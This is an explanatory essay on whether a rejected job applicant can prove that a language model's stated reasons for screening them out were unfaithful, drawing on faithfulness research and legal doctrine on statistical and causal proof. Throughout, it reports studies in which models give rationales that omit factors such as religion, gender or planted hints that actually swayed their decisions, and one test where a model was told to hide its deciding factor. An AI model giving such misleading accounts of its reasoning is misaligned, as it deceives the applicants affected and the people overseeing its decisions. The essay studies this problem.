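# Proving that a language model's stated reasons for one applicant were unfaithful

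## What an applicant claims in calling a rationale unfaithful

An unfaithful rationale is a statement of reasons that misreports what influenced a decision. The term comes from research on large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Employers use these models to screen job applications, and a model that rejects an applicant can also generate reasons for the rejection. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) reports that roughly 90% of employers "allegedly" use AI tools of some kind to filter or rank candidates. Researchers have repeatedly found that a model's stated reasons can omit or misstate what influenced its decision, but a rejected applicant has to show that this happened in one particular rejection.

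### How a model screens a file

A screening run begins with a prompt, the text that the employer's software sends to the model. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026) prints its prompt in full. The prompt first describes the model as an assistant that screens applicants for recruiters. It then gives the job description, the CV and nine questions with fixed forms of answer, such as what share of the required skills appear in the CV. Ordinary software combines the model's answers into a score from 0 to 100, with a weight of 30 for required skills and 25 for relevant experience. A cut-off (50 in one of the paper's analyses) determines whether the applicant is classed as fit or not fit.

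That prompt collects scores and no written reasons. Other systems request a verdict directly. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) lists the forms a verdict can take: a shortlist recommendation, a grade, a number, a separate assessment of each qualification, or a comparison between candidates. It also describes the model as part of a larger system in which software prepares the documents, the output is recorded, and a person or an automatic rule then acts on it. "Decision" here means the model's own verdict on the file, whether or not a recruiter looks at it afterwards. "Rationale" means the reasons the model states for that verdict.

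Chance enters when the model writes. It produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a score for every token it could write next, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws one token. The setting called temperature controls how much room the draw leaves for unlikely tokens. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, the probability of that token is

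*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*).

Suppose that at temperature 1 a model writes "reject" with probability 0.7 and "interview" with probability 0.3. Halving the temperature squares the 7 to 3 odds, which raises the probability of "reject" to about 0.84. As the temperature approaches zero, that probability approaches 1. AWS's developer documentation page *inference parameters* says that a lower temperature makes the distribution steeper and the responses more deterministic.

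At temperature 1, then, three out of ten identical files in this illustration would get an interview. An employer cannot always remove this randomness. Anthropic's *Method*, a reference page for programmers, says that the default temperature is 1.0 and that even 0.0 does not make results fully deterministic. Ul Haq and colleagues could not lower the temperature for the two GPT-6 models they tested, because these models accept only the default when reasoning is switched on. The interface also offers no seed (a number that would fix the random draws). When they sent 572 unchanged CVs through each model seven times, 5.6% of the verdicts from GPT-6 Luna and 1.7% of those from GPT-6.1 Sol differed from the model's most common verdict on the same CV.

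A run is one complete execution of the model on one file, and it produces one decision and one rationale. A file's rejection tendency is the share of runs under fixed settings that end in rejection. An applicant normally receives the result of one run and does not learn the file's rejection tendency.

### Whether the decision or the rationale comes first

The person who writes the prompt chooses whether the model gives its answer or its reasons first. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) contains two prompts for the same interview decision. One permits only "Yes" or "No". The other requires one or two sentences of reasoning and then the answer. A designer could also request the answer before the reasons. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), calls the two orders explain-then-predict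 and predict-then-explain.

The order matters because each token depends only on the text before it. Once the model has written "reject", nothing it writes later can have caused that word. *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (2022) makes this point for a model that always takes the most probable token. It also holds when tokens are sampled at random, since the model does not go back and revise.

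A rationale written after the decision can be accurate. The model still has the file in its input, and whatever made "reject" likely may also make an accurate account of it likely. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, gave small open models a quiz question with several possible answers, each with a short profile, and then asked which answer the model had ruled out and why. One model said it had ruled out a film because its profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence that stated a death and asked the question afresh, the model switched to that film. An unrelated sentence of similar length did not change its choice. So the stated reason named something the choice depended on, at least the second time. Rastogi writes that it is still unknown whether a stated reason caused the original decision. His "candidates"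 were also quiz answers, not job applicants.

Putting the rationale first lets it influence the decision, because the model generates the decision from text that includes the rationale. But Sun notes that a coherent chain of reasoning can still be a justification after the fact. For example, something in a CV might make a rejection likely from the start, and the model might write a respectable objection before rejecting the applicant. The objection would then influence the decision, but nothing in the rationale would show what prompted the objection.

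### The career-break example

The later discussion refers throughout to the following invented case. Someone applies for a job as team lead. The employer's system runs a language model on the file once, at temperature 1, and the model rejects the applicant. Its rationale is "no evidence of managing staff". The CV shows a two-year career break, which the rationale doesn't mention. The applicant believes the break caused the rejection.

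*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways in which a rationale can be unfaithful. It is incomplete if it omits any factor in the file that had a causal effect on the model's answer, and unsound if it cites any factor that had none. The applicant's rationale omits the career break and cites the lack of management experience, so it could be incomplete, unsound, or both.

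Incompleteness is the odder of the two charges, because it treats an omission as a claim. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, defend this on the grounds that an explanation that names some parts of the input implies that the rest did not count. In their opening example, also from hiring, they asked GPT-3.5 (now long superseded) to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. Over 100 trials it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited traits and skills in about 84% of the trials and age in about two thirds, but never gender.

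Read literally, though, the definition makes nearly every rationale unfaithful. Almost any detail of a CV, even the wording of a job title, might slightly shift the probability of rejection, and no one-line rationale could list them all. Matton and colleagues avoid this problem by treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. They estimate how strongly each factor affects the answers and how often the explanations cite it as an influence, then calculate the correlation between the two. An applicant similarly needs to claim that the break affected the decision enough to make a rationale that omits it misleading.

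### False, unconvincing and unfair rationales

Suppose the applicant's CV does contain a line about supervising six technicians. The applicant would naturally point to that line in reply to the rejection. The line is evidence of managing staff, so it proves that the rationale is false, but not that it is unfaithful. The model may have overlooked the line or given it no weight, and rejected the file for exactly the reason stated, in which case the rationale is faithful even though the decision was bad.

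In Rastogi's quiz data, about 32% of the specific reasons for ruling out an answer made this sort of error, naming a gap that the profile in the model's input did not have. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) attributes some of the confusion to researchers using "faithfulness" both for agreement with the input text and for agreement with the process that led to the answer. The applicant's complaint concerns only the second meaning.

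A rationale can also be true of the file but unfaithful. If the CV doesn't mention managing staff, a rationale that says so is accurate, but the break may still have decided the matter. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) states the general rule that an objectively correct explanation need not be faithful, since a model can reach the same conclusion in another way. This case is harder for the applicant, who has no misstatement to point to.

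Asking whether the rationale is convincing doesn't help much either. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) uses "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to people and "faithfulness" for how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning, and warns against conflating them. A sensible recruiter might write "No evidence of managing staff" about a would-be team lead, but that is not evidence that this reason influenced the model's decision. A clumsy or petty reason may still be faithful. Similarly, a stated reason can fit the decision without having influenced it. Roy and colleagues check whether decisions and stated reasons fit together, and state that their audit does not establish whether an explanation represents the model's internal computation.

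Unfairness is a different complaint. If the stated reason had been "two-year career break", the applicant could have objected that a break is a poor reason to reject anyone, but could hardly have called the rationale unfaithful. The reason hidden by an unfaithful rationale may also be a fair one, such as a missing certificate that the job did require. People tend to raise the two complaints together because an employer would often struggle to defend the hidden reason openly.

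### What the complaint contains

An applicant who says "They turned me down for the break and the rest is a pretext" is making at least three claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

One claim is that the break mattered. If it did, the rationale is incomplete, though the lack of management experience could also have mattered, perhaps more. An experimenter would test the claim with a copy of the application that omits the break but is otherwise unchanged.

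Another claim is that the lack cited in the rationale did not matter to the decision, which would make the rationale unsound. To test this, the edit has to add a line of management experience that the file did not have, much as Rastogi added the missing death. A charge of pretext depends on this claim. Without it, the applicant has shown only that the employer left out some of its reasons.

The remaining claim is that this run would not have ended in rejection without the break. This is stronger than claiming that the break made rejection more likely, which can be true even if this run would have ended in rejection anyway. The break and the lack of management experience may also each have been enough for rejection, in which case removing only one would not have changed the outcome.

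The applicant needs only one of the first two claims to call the rationale unfaithful, but needs the third to say that the break was why they didn't get the interview. When a model's answers vary by chance, researchers mostly measure influence by comparing the distribution of answers before and after an edit. That distribution describes how the model answers for a file over many runs, while the applicant's claim is about one run.

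All this is some way from a statement such as "this model's rationales are unfaithful in 30% of cases" (the figure is invented). That is an average result, a finding about many cases taken together. It would be true if the applicant's rationale were among the 30%, and equally true if it were among the other 70%. Matton and colleagues keep the levels apart in their notation. They write *F*(*x*) for the faithfulness of a model's explanations on a single question *x*, and define the faithfulness over a whole set of *N* questions as the mean:

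*F*(*X*) = (1/*N*) Σ *F*(*x*).

Many different sets of individual values give the same mean. Even *F*(*x*), the more specific quantity, describes the explanations the model tends to give for one question. Matton and colleagues estimate it from repeated answers and use data from the other questions in the set to make the estimate more stable. In the nursing example, the evidence that gender had an influence came from two hundred answers, and nobody tested any of the explanations individually.

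There are four main views on how the applicant could get from evidence about many applicants to a claim about their own rejection. The first is that averages cannot support such a claim, because no finding about many cases can establish what happened in one. The second is that averages can support it if a career break raises the rejection rate so much that it probably explains this rejection too. The third is that the applicant should run the model many times on their own file, with and without the break, and treat the difference in how often it rejects them as proof. The fourth is that the burden of proof should shift, so that the organisation loses unless it shows that its rationale was true.

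## The view that average results cannot decide one case

Defenders of this view can accept the research showing that models often leave influential factors out of their rationales, and even that this must happen to some real applicants every week. They deny only that an applicant can infer "this happened to me" from "this happens to people with career breaks". The view therefore has to be defensible even given the best available evidence about average results, which has improved considerably in the past few years.

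### From planted hints to unmentioned factors

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known early test. The researchers planted a hint in the prompt, for example by arranging the sample questions so that the correct option was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions and gave reasons that did not mention the pattern. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), Mayne, Kang and colleagues argue that such tests become less useful as models improve, because the tests detect nothing once the hints no longer change models' answers. Their online summary dates this change to Claude Opus 4, which had begun to ignore the hints reliably. Anthropic dropped the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

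Tests with planted hints don't resemble an applicant's situation, because nobody hides an answer in a CV. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked instead for ordinary features of a file that change decisions without appearing among the model's stated reasons. They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 (newer models have since replaced all three), on 1,336 CVs, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications.

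For each task, a separate model read 30 of the files and proposed factors that might sway a decision, such as gender or a formal writing style. Another model then wrote two versions of each file that differed, as far as possible, only in that factor. A third model checked the edits, and this check removed 42% of the candidate factors. It removed CV length, for example, because shortening a CV also cuts achievements. The model under test then gave one response to each version, at temperature 0.7.

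The statistical test, McNemar's test, ignores every pair of versions that got the same decision and counts only the flips. Let *b* be the number of files that the model accepted only in the version with the factor, and *c* the number that it accepted only in the version without it. If the factor has no influence, a flip is as likely to go one way as the other, so *b* and *c* should be about equal. The test measures how far they depart from equality:

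(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*).

The effect is the difference between the two acceptance rates, or (*b* − *c*)/*n* for *n* pairs. If 1,000 pairs produced 100 flips, 68 in one direction and 32 in the other, the effect would be (68 − 32)/1,000, or 3.6 percentage points. Chance alone would produce an imbalance that large less than once in a thousand tries. Arcuschin and colleagues set a stricter significance threshold than usual because they tested so many factors, typically 30 to 190 for each model.

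A factor that passes this test has an influence, but the model's rationales may cite it openly. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore used another model to check whether the rationales from the flipped pairs cited the factor as a reason. Merely repeating a detail from the file did not count as citing it, though dismissing the detail as irrelevant did. If the rationales cited a factor in more than 30% of the flipped cases, the researchers dropped it from their list of unmentioned factors. This removed some factors with large effects. In one hiring test, an address in the employer's city instead of a distant country raised acceptance by 20 points, but the rationales cited location every time.

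The remaining hiring effects were much smaller, about 3 to 5 points. Five of the seven models favoured female applicants, and five favoured applicants whose names or affiliations suggested they were Black. QwQ-32B also favoured Spanish speakers for a job whose description did not mention languages. Models showed similar preferences for women and minorities in loan and admissions decisions, and three favoured loan applications written in better English. To check the method, the researchers instructed one model to base its decisions on a particular factor and conceal it. They found the concealed factor in 34 of 40 trials.

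### The loan example

The paper opens with two versions of an application that Claude Sonnet 4 assessed, which differ only in the sentence giving the applicant's religion. The model approved one version and rejected the other, and neither rationale cites religion. Both rationales discuss the same debt-to-income ratio, which is an insurmountable concern in the rejection but is outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the approval.

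Across the loan files, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, with a p-value of 9.15 × 10⁻⁷. Its rationales cited religion in 12.4% of the flipped cases, well under the 30% limit. The paper reports 2,500 inputs, but its results table marks this test as stopped early, so the number of pairs may have been smaller.

The p-value means that if religion had no influence on these decisions, an imbalance this large would occur less than once in a million tries. This is very strong evidence that religion influenced some of the decisions. But the p-value is not the probability that religion determined any particular decision, and it depends heavily on how many files the researchers tested. In the invented example, the p-value was about 0.0003. With 4,000 pairs and the same proportions (272 flips against 128), it would fall below one in a trillion. The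 effect would still be 3.6 points, and no applicant would have any better reason to think that the factor had determined the outcome of their case.

An effect of 3.7 points amounts to 37 extra approvals per 1,000 applications. Arcuschin and colleagues report that between 5% and 20% of files, depending on the test, got different decisions in the two versions. So for a borrower picked at random, changing the sentence would probably have made no difference.

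Even a flip doesn't show that the edit changed the decision, because each version got only one response. If a model approves a given file with probability *q*, two independent responses to the same text will give different decisions with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). That is half the time for a borderline file (*q* = 0.5) and 18% of the time when *q* = 0.9. The two decisions in the paper's example might therefore have differed even without the edit, and a borderline file could also produce the striking contrast between their rationales by chance.

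In the invented example, 32 of the 100 flips went against the trend. If those were all chance, chance presumably produced about 32 flips in the other direction too. Nearly half of the 68 flips that seem to show the effect would then have nothing to do with the factor, and you couldn't tell from an individual pair whether its flip was one of them. Over many files the random flips roughly cancel out, so the surplus of 36 is good evidence even though no single flip is. A real applicant has even less evidence, because the employer's model read only one version of the file.

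The 12.4% figure helps an applicant even less, because anyone who has received a rationale can read it to see whether it mentions the career break. The applicant still needs evidence that the break influenced the decision.

An average also describes a particular model on a particular task. Arcuschin and colleagues found that fluency in English affected some models' loan decisions without being mentioned in their stated reasons. In hiring, the same factor had a large effect but was cited in 79% of the rationales. They also repeated the loan test on one model with five random seeds. A preference for women appeared in all five runs, but a preference for ethnic minorities appeared in only two. They do not report career breaks as an unmentioned factor for any model, so the applicant for the team lead job would first need someone to run a comparable study.

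### When the organisation relies on an average

Employers can make the same mistake in their own favour. An employer could point out that models usually cite the factors that affect their decisions. For example, Arcuschin and colleagues found that 107 factors had a significant effect on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, one of the models they tested, in the loan task, and its rationales cited 104 of them often enough to pass the 30% mark. The employer could also cite Mayne and colleagues, who set out to show that models' explanations have some value.

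They start from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They took records from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover, and paired each record with a similar one from the same dataset. In six of the datasets, the two records differed in at most two features. The seventh consisted of moral dilemmas, which they paired by a different method. They gave the resulting 7,000 pairs to 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

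The model under test answered the first question and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted how it would answer the second, once knowing only its first answer and once with the explanation as well. If *A*₀ is the accuracy of the predictions without the explanation and *A*₁ the accuracy with it, the score is

(*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀),

the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to about 82%, a score of 34.7%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 36.5%. To find out whether any sensible explanation would have done as well, Mayne and colleagues substituted explanations from other models that had given the same answer. These helped less, by 1.7 to 4.3 points depending on the model family, so the models' own explanations do seem to contain some information about how they decide.

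But between about 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. The rate for GPT-5.2 was 7.7%. In one of its cases, a car will kill four men if it continues and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that, with the numbers equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men, although a reader relying on its explanation would have predicted that it would continue.

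Each question got only one answer in this study too, so the reversal is a single observation and could be chance. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question, which makes chance less plausible but doesn't rule it out.

An employer that defends one rationale with GPT-5.2's score of 34.7% is therefore making the same unsupported inference as the applicant, from an average to a single case. The average also hides large differences between subjects. The mean score across models was 42.8% for diabetes and 6% for the moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B's explanations made predictions substantially worse. Mayne and colleagues describe their measure as average-case and warn that it may give too little assurance where safety is critical.

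### Framework and diagnostic evidence

Courts have long had to apply research on groups to disputes about individuals. *Group to Individual (G2i) Inference in Scientific Expert Testimony* (Faigman, Monahan and Slobogin, 2014) distinguishes framework evidence, which describes a general research finding, from diagnostic evidence, which addresses whether the case before the court is an instance of that finding. The 3.7-point loan result would be framework evidence. A witness who also said that religion was the reason for one borrower's rejection would be giving diagnostic evidence, and would need further grounds for it.

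Psychologists who study eyewitnesses know a great deal about what makes identifications go wrong, such as the presence of a weapon or a badly run line-up. According to Faigman and colleagues, almost all of them agree that an expert cannot use this research to judge whether a particular witness was mistaken, or even to estimate the probability.

In cases about toxic chemicals, courts separate proof about people in general from proof about one person. Someone who blames dry-cleaning fluid for their leukaemia must first show that the chemical causes leukaemia in people with a comparable exposure (general causation), and then that it caused their own (specific causation). In 1993, the Supreme Court told judges to examine the scientific validity of expert evidence. Faigman and colleagues found 17 federal cases that discussed the distinction in substance before then and 512 afterwards.

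*Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011) comes closest to the applicant's problem. A sociologist testified for female employees that Wal-Mart's way of deciding pay and promotion left it vulnerable to gender bias. He could not say how often stereotypes played a meaningful part in those decisions, and the Supreme Court held that his evidence fell far short of proving a general policy of discrimination.

These authorities support only a milder version of this view. Faigman and colleagues think framework evidence is often useful to a jury, and their article is mainly about what experts may testify to, so it leaves open how much a general finding can prove. Judges are also inconsistent. Some have excluded eyewitness experts because their testimony did not address the witness in the case, while courts routinely let doctors give opinions about the cause of one patient's illness.

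### McCleskey v. Kemp

The best-known American decision against statistical proof is *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987). Georgia had sentenced Warren McCleskey, a Black man, to death for killing a white police officer. His lawyers relied on a study of more than 2,000 Georgia murder cases from the 1970s, for which David Baldus and colleagues had collected data on some 230 non-racial variables that might explain the sentences. Defendants received a death sentence in 11% of the cases with white victims and 1% of those with Black victims. After adjustment for 39 of the variables, the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high when the victim was white.

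The Supreme Court assumed the study was valid but still ruled against McCleskey, five to four. It held that he had to prove that the decision-makers in his own case acted with a discriminatory purpose, and that the study could not prove this.

The decision is a weaker precedent for language models than it first appears. An applicant who calls a rationale unfaithful does not have to prove anyone's purpose. The Baldus study also combined the decisions of many prosecutors and juries, so it was weak evidence of how any one of them had reasoned. The Court noted that it had accepted statistics as proof in employment cases, partly because they involved fewer decision-making bodies and fewer relevant variables. An employer that sends every CV to the same model with the same prompt has, in effect, a single decision-maker.

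### Buses and gatecrashers

Civil courts ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, and philosophers have tried to explain why statistics alone seem inadequate even when they meet that standard. In one standard example, a bus forces a car off the road at night. The driver cannot identify the bus, but the Blue Bus Company runs 80% of the buses in town. In another, from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, 1,000 people attend a rodeo and only 499 have paid. The organiser sues one spectator, picked at random, for the price of a ticket. The probability that this spectator did not pay is 50.1%. Yet most people think that neither the spectator nor the bus company should lose on such evidence alone. If it were enough, the organiser could win against all 1,000 spectators, including the 499 who paid.

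Judith Jarvis Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, argues that statistical evidence lacks a causal connection to the particular event. If a witness saw the man climb the fence, his climbing it helped cause the testimony. But his failure to pay does not similarly help explain why the statistical evidence points to him in particular.

*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) proposes testing instead whether the evidence would have been different if the accusation had been false. A witness would probably not have reported a man climbing the fence if he had bought a ticket, but the attendance figures would still have made it likely that he hadn't. The paper also gives a practical reason why the law should care. If courts held people liable on attendance figures, buying a ticket would not protect a spectator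 from being sued, so the threat of liability would give nobody a reason to buy one.

A study finding that career breaks raise the rejection rate by five points would fail both tests. This applicant's rejection did not contribute to that figure, and the figure would be the same if they had been rejected entirely for lack of management experience. The hiring effects that Arcuschin and colleagues found are also a much weaker starting point than the bus company's 80%. Converting them into a probability for one applicant requires further assumptions and quantities, such as the relative risk and the probability of necessity.

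### The reply that all evidence is general

The main reply is that supposedly individual evidence also depends on averages, an argument Frederick Schauer develops at length in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). A court believes the witness at the fence because people with decent eyesight, in decent light, are usually right about such things. That is also a generalisation about a group, and this witness may be an exception to it. If averages could not support a conclusion about one case, eyewitness evidence would be worthless too.

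Faigman and colleagues point out that forensic DNA experts give a statistic, the probability that a random member of the population would match. Experts on bite marks and firearms have often claimed that a match excludes every other set of teeth or gun in the world, although their methods are far less powerful. A court that insisted on evidence that sounds specific to the individual would therefore favor these weaker methods over DNA.

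DNA evidence can pass both Thomson's test and that of Enoch and colleagues. If the blood at the scene is the defendant's, it is there because he bled there, and the sample would very probably not have matched him if someone else had bled there instead. The statistics help a court interpret a trace left by the event. The reply therefore answers anyone who wants evidence free of generalisations, but it doesn't show that the organiser should win against the spectator at the rodeo. An applicant who has only a study of other people's files is in the organiser's position, because the study contains no trace of the model's run on their own file.

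The strict version of the view, that averages can never decide a single case, still has an implausible consequence. Suppose a model rejected 95% of applicants with a career break and 5% of otherwise identical applicants without one. On the strict view, these rates would prove nothing about why the model rejected a particular applicant with a break. Effects of 3 to 5 points are too small to expose this problem, so the view's defenders can win the argument about the loan example without having shown that a much larger effect would also be insufficient.

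## The view that strong average results can support one applicant's claim

Supporters of this view start from the example that is a problem for the strict view, a model that rejects 95% of applicants with a career break and 5% of otherwise identical applicants without one. Of every 100 applicants with a break, the model rejects 95, and it would have rejected about 5 if none of them had taken a break. The break therefore made the difference for at least 90 of the 95, and anyone picked at random from the 95 has about a 95% chance of being one of those 90. It would be odd to call that person's claim unproven, even though nobody has examined their file.

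Supporters agree with Schauer that all evidence about individuals rests on generalisations, so they think these figures differ from eyewitness testimony only in degree. They can also argue that the rodeo is a poor comparison, because each spectator decided separately whether to pay and the attendance figures only count those decisions. An employer's model applies the same learned parameters and the same prompt to every file, so a study of how it treats career breaks tests the mechanism that rejected this applicant. The incentive problem that Enoch and colleagues raised is also smaller here, because an employer can reduce its liability by replacing a model that penalises career breaks.

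None of this shows that a small average effect can support one applicant's claim. Supporters of the view need a rule for how strong the average effect must be, and the closest thing to such a rule comes from the law on toxic injuries.

### A relative risk above 2

A plaintiff who has proved general causation must still prove specific causation, meaning that the exposure caused their own illness. Sanders, Faigman and colleagues point out in *Differential Etiology* (2021) that no separate science exists for this step. Scientists mostly study what an exposure does to groups, so the evidence about one plaintiff is often the same group data used to prove general causation.

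Courts use relative risk to get from group results to one person's claim. Relative risk is the rate of illness among people with the exposure divided by the rate among people without it. Suppose a disease develops in 10 of every 1,000 unexposed workers and 25 of every 1,000 exposed workers, which gives a relative risk of 2.5. If the exposure caused the difference, it accounts for 15 of the 25 cases, or 60%. In general the share is 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the relative risk. The share is more than half when RR is above 2, so a more than doubled risk seems to meet the civil standard of proof.

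Courts have been receptive to this argument, and Sanders and colleagues agree that it is appealing in theory. But they find a relative risk above 2 less persuasive if it comes from a single study, if other research makes the causal link implausible, or if the margin of error reaches well below 2. They add that the research must fit the plaintiff, since a doubled risk in adults, for example, may not apply to a child.

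In one case they discuss, a woman blamed the cholesterol drug Lipitor for her diabetes. Her own expert put the drug's relative risk at 1.6, which means the drug causes 37.5% of diabetes cases among people who take it. The expert also accepted much higher relative risks for her other risk factors, including 12 for her weight gain as an adult. The court excluded the expert's opinion that the drug had caused her diabetes.

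Most of the known hiring effects would also fall short. The unmentioned preferences found by Arcuschin and colleagues changed acceptance rates by about 3 to 5 percentage points. A rise in the rejection rate from 4% to 8% would double the risk of rejection, but the same 4-point rise from 40% to 44% gives a relative risk of only 1.1.

### The probability of necessity

An applicant rejected with the break wants to know how likely the model would have been to accept them without it. This is called the probability of necessity. Rejection rates put bounds on this probability but usually don't determine its exact value.

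Let *p*₁ be the rejection rate with the break and *p*₀ the rate without it. Every file belongs to one of four groups, according to what the model would do with each version:

| What the model would do | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Reject the file with or without the break | *a* |
| Reject it only with the break | *b* |
| Reject it only without the break | *c* |
| Accept it with or without the break | *d* |

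The rate with the break is *p*₁ = *a* + *b*, and the rate without it is *p*₀ = *a* + *c*. The break was necessary for the rejections in group *b*, so the probability of necessity is *b*/*p*₁. A study can measure *p*₁ and *p*₀ but not *b*, because nobody sees both outcomes for the same decision.

Group *a* cannot be larger than *p*₀. So *b*, which equals *p*₁ − *a*, must be at least *p*₁ − *p*₀. Nor can *b* be larger than *p*₁, or larger than 1 − *p*₀, since the model accepts every file in group *b* when the break is absent. Dividing by *p*₁ gives

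max(0, (*p*₁ − *p*₀)/*p*₁) ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(1, (1 − *p*₀)/*p*₁).

When *p*₁ exceeds *p*₀, the lower bound is 1 − 1/RR, the same share that the toxic-injury cases use.

The derivation assumes that *p*₀ is the rate at which the model would have rejected the people with breaks if they had not taken those breaks. This holds if breaks occurred at random, or in experiments that run each file with and without the break, provided the edit changes nothing else. It may not hold in an employer's ordinary records, because people with breaks may also be older or have less experience.

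If *p*₁ = 44% and *p*₀ = 40%, the lower bound is 4/44, or about 9%. The upper bound is 100%, because its formula gives 60/44, which is more than 1. Both extremes are possible. Out of 100 files, the model might reject 40 in both versions, reject 4 only with the break, and accept the other 56 in both. The break would then be necessary for 4 of the 44 rejections. The model might instead reject 44 files only with the break, reject a different 40 only without it, and accept the remaining 16 in both versions. The break would then be necessary for all 44 rejections. The two rejection rates are the same in both scenarios, so no larger study of those rates could distinguish between them.

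A common way to narrow the range is to assume that the break never helps anyone. Group *c* is then empty and the probability equals its lower bound, 9%. To get a higher figure from these rates, an applicant has to argue that the model favours some people because of their breaks. That argument is awkward for the applicant but not absurd, because a model might treat one break as a worrying gap and another as useful experience of caring for someone.

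### When the relative risk is below 2

Some courts have applied the doubling rule in reverse. In the *Daubert* litigation over a morning-sickness drug, Judge Alex Kozinski argued that a relative risk below 2 suggests that the drug probably did not cause the plaintiff's injury, and Texas courts have treated 2 as a nearly strict threshold. Sanders and colleagues reject this inference because the relative risk sets only a lower bound on the probability of causation. With rates of 44% and 40%, the lower bound is 9%, so the probability could be anywhere from 9% to 100%.

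The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have raised a related objection since the late 1980s. An exposure can bring on an illness that the person would have developed later anyway. If a study counts cases at the end of twenty years, someone who falls ill in year 5 instead of year 15 adds nothing to the difference between the groups, although they lost ten healthy years to the exposure. The number of extra cases therefore understates, perhaps severely, how many people the exposure harmed, and the study can't show by how much. A relative risk of 1.5 is compatible with harm to most of the exposed people who fell ill.

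A single hiring decision has no equivalent of falling ill ten years early. But the break may have contributed to a rejection that another weakness would have caused anyway, and the difference between *p*₁ and *p*₀ also leaves out such cases. They would not help an applicant prove that they were denied an interview because of the break, but they could still make a rationale incomplete.

The upper bound can help the employer. Suppose the model rejects 90% of applicants without a break and 95% of those with one. The probability of necessity is then at most 10/95, or about 11%, so this applicant would probably have been rejected even without the break. The doubling rule can never be satisfied for a job this selective, because a rejection rate can't exceed 100% and the relative risk therefore can't exceed 1/*p*₀, which here is 1.11. Even if the model rejected everyone with a break, 90% of them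 would have been rejected without it.

Many employers reject most applicants, and when *p*₀ is above one half, no average effect, however large, can show that a given applicant would probably have been accepted without the break.

### Choosing the comparison group

An applicant's best reply is that the 90% is the wrong figure because it covers everyone who applied, including people with no relevant qualifications. Among applicants who meet the job's requirements, the model might reject 20% of those without a break and 60% of those with one. The relative risk is then 3, and the lower bound is 67%.

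Sanders and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with invented cancer rates for women who do or don't take oestrogen. Among women who are not obese, oestrogen raises the yearly rate from 50 to 200 per 100,000, a relative risk of 4. Among obese women, it raises the rate from 150 to 300. Oestrogen adds 150 cases per 100,000 in both groups, but the relative risk for obese women is 2, exactly at the threshold. Comparing an obese woman who takes oestrogen with a woman who has neither risk factor gives a relative risk of 6, because that comparison also includes the effect of obesity.

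The applicant for the team lead job faces the same choice of comparison group. If we compared them with people who have uninterrupted careers in management, we would attribute the effect of their missing management experience to the career break. A fair comparison is with people who also lack management experience but have no break.

Looking at narrower groups can also reveal effects that an average hides. Sanders and colleagues repeat an example by Philip Dawid, a statistician and co-author of the article. In it, 30% of headaches go away within half an hour with aspirin and 12% without it, so if someone took aspirin and recovered, the probability that they needed it is at least 60%. Suppose that half the population has a gene variant that prevents recovery after taking aspirin, and that the other half never recover without aspirin. Anyone who took aspirin and recovered must then belong to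 the second half, so the probability that they needed it rises to 100%, even though the overall recovery rates are unchanged.

Something similar could explain the rates of 44% and 40%. Suppose half of the applicants with breaks used them to complete a relevant degree. For them, the break lowers the rejection rate from 50% to 18%. For everyone else, it raises the rate from 30% to 70%. The averages are still 40% and 44%, but an applicant with an unexplained break now has a relative risk of 2.3 and a lower bound of 57%. Even someone who didn't know what the applicant had done during the break could raise the bound from 9% to 45%, because most of the rejected applicants with breaks (35 out of 44) are in the group that the break harms.

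So the answer depends on the group, and an applicant belongs to many groups, such as people with two-year breaks, people over 50, people applying for this job, and people with three-page CVs. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Someone who searches through enough groups will probably find one in which the relative risk exceeds 2 by chance, so the applicant needs to justify the choice of group without relying on the result. Sanders and colleagues generally prefer relevant subgroups, but warn that estimates become less precise as the groups become smaller.

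The applicant doesn't have to show that the break mattered more than the lack of management experience. Smoking increases the risk of lung cancer about tenfold and heavy asbestos exposure about fivefold, but Sanders and colleagues know of no court that has excluded a smoker's expert evidence against an asbestos company because smoking is the bigger risk. Two factors can both be necessary for the same outcome, so their probabilities of necessity can add up to more than one. A high relative risk for the break therefore doesn't prove pretext, because the lack of management experience may also have been necessary for the rejection.

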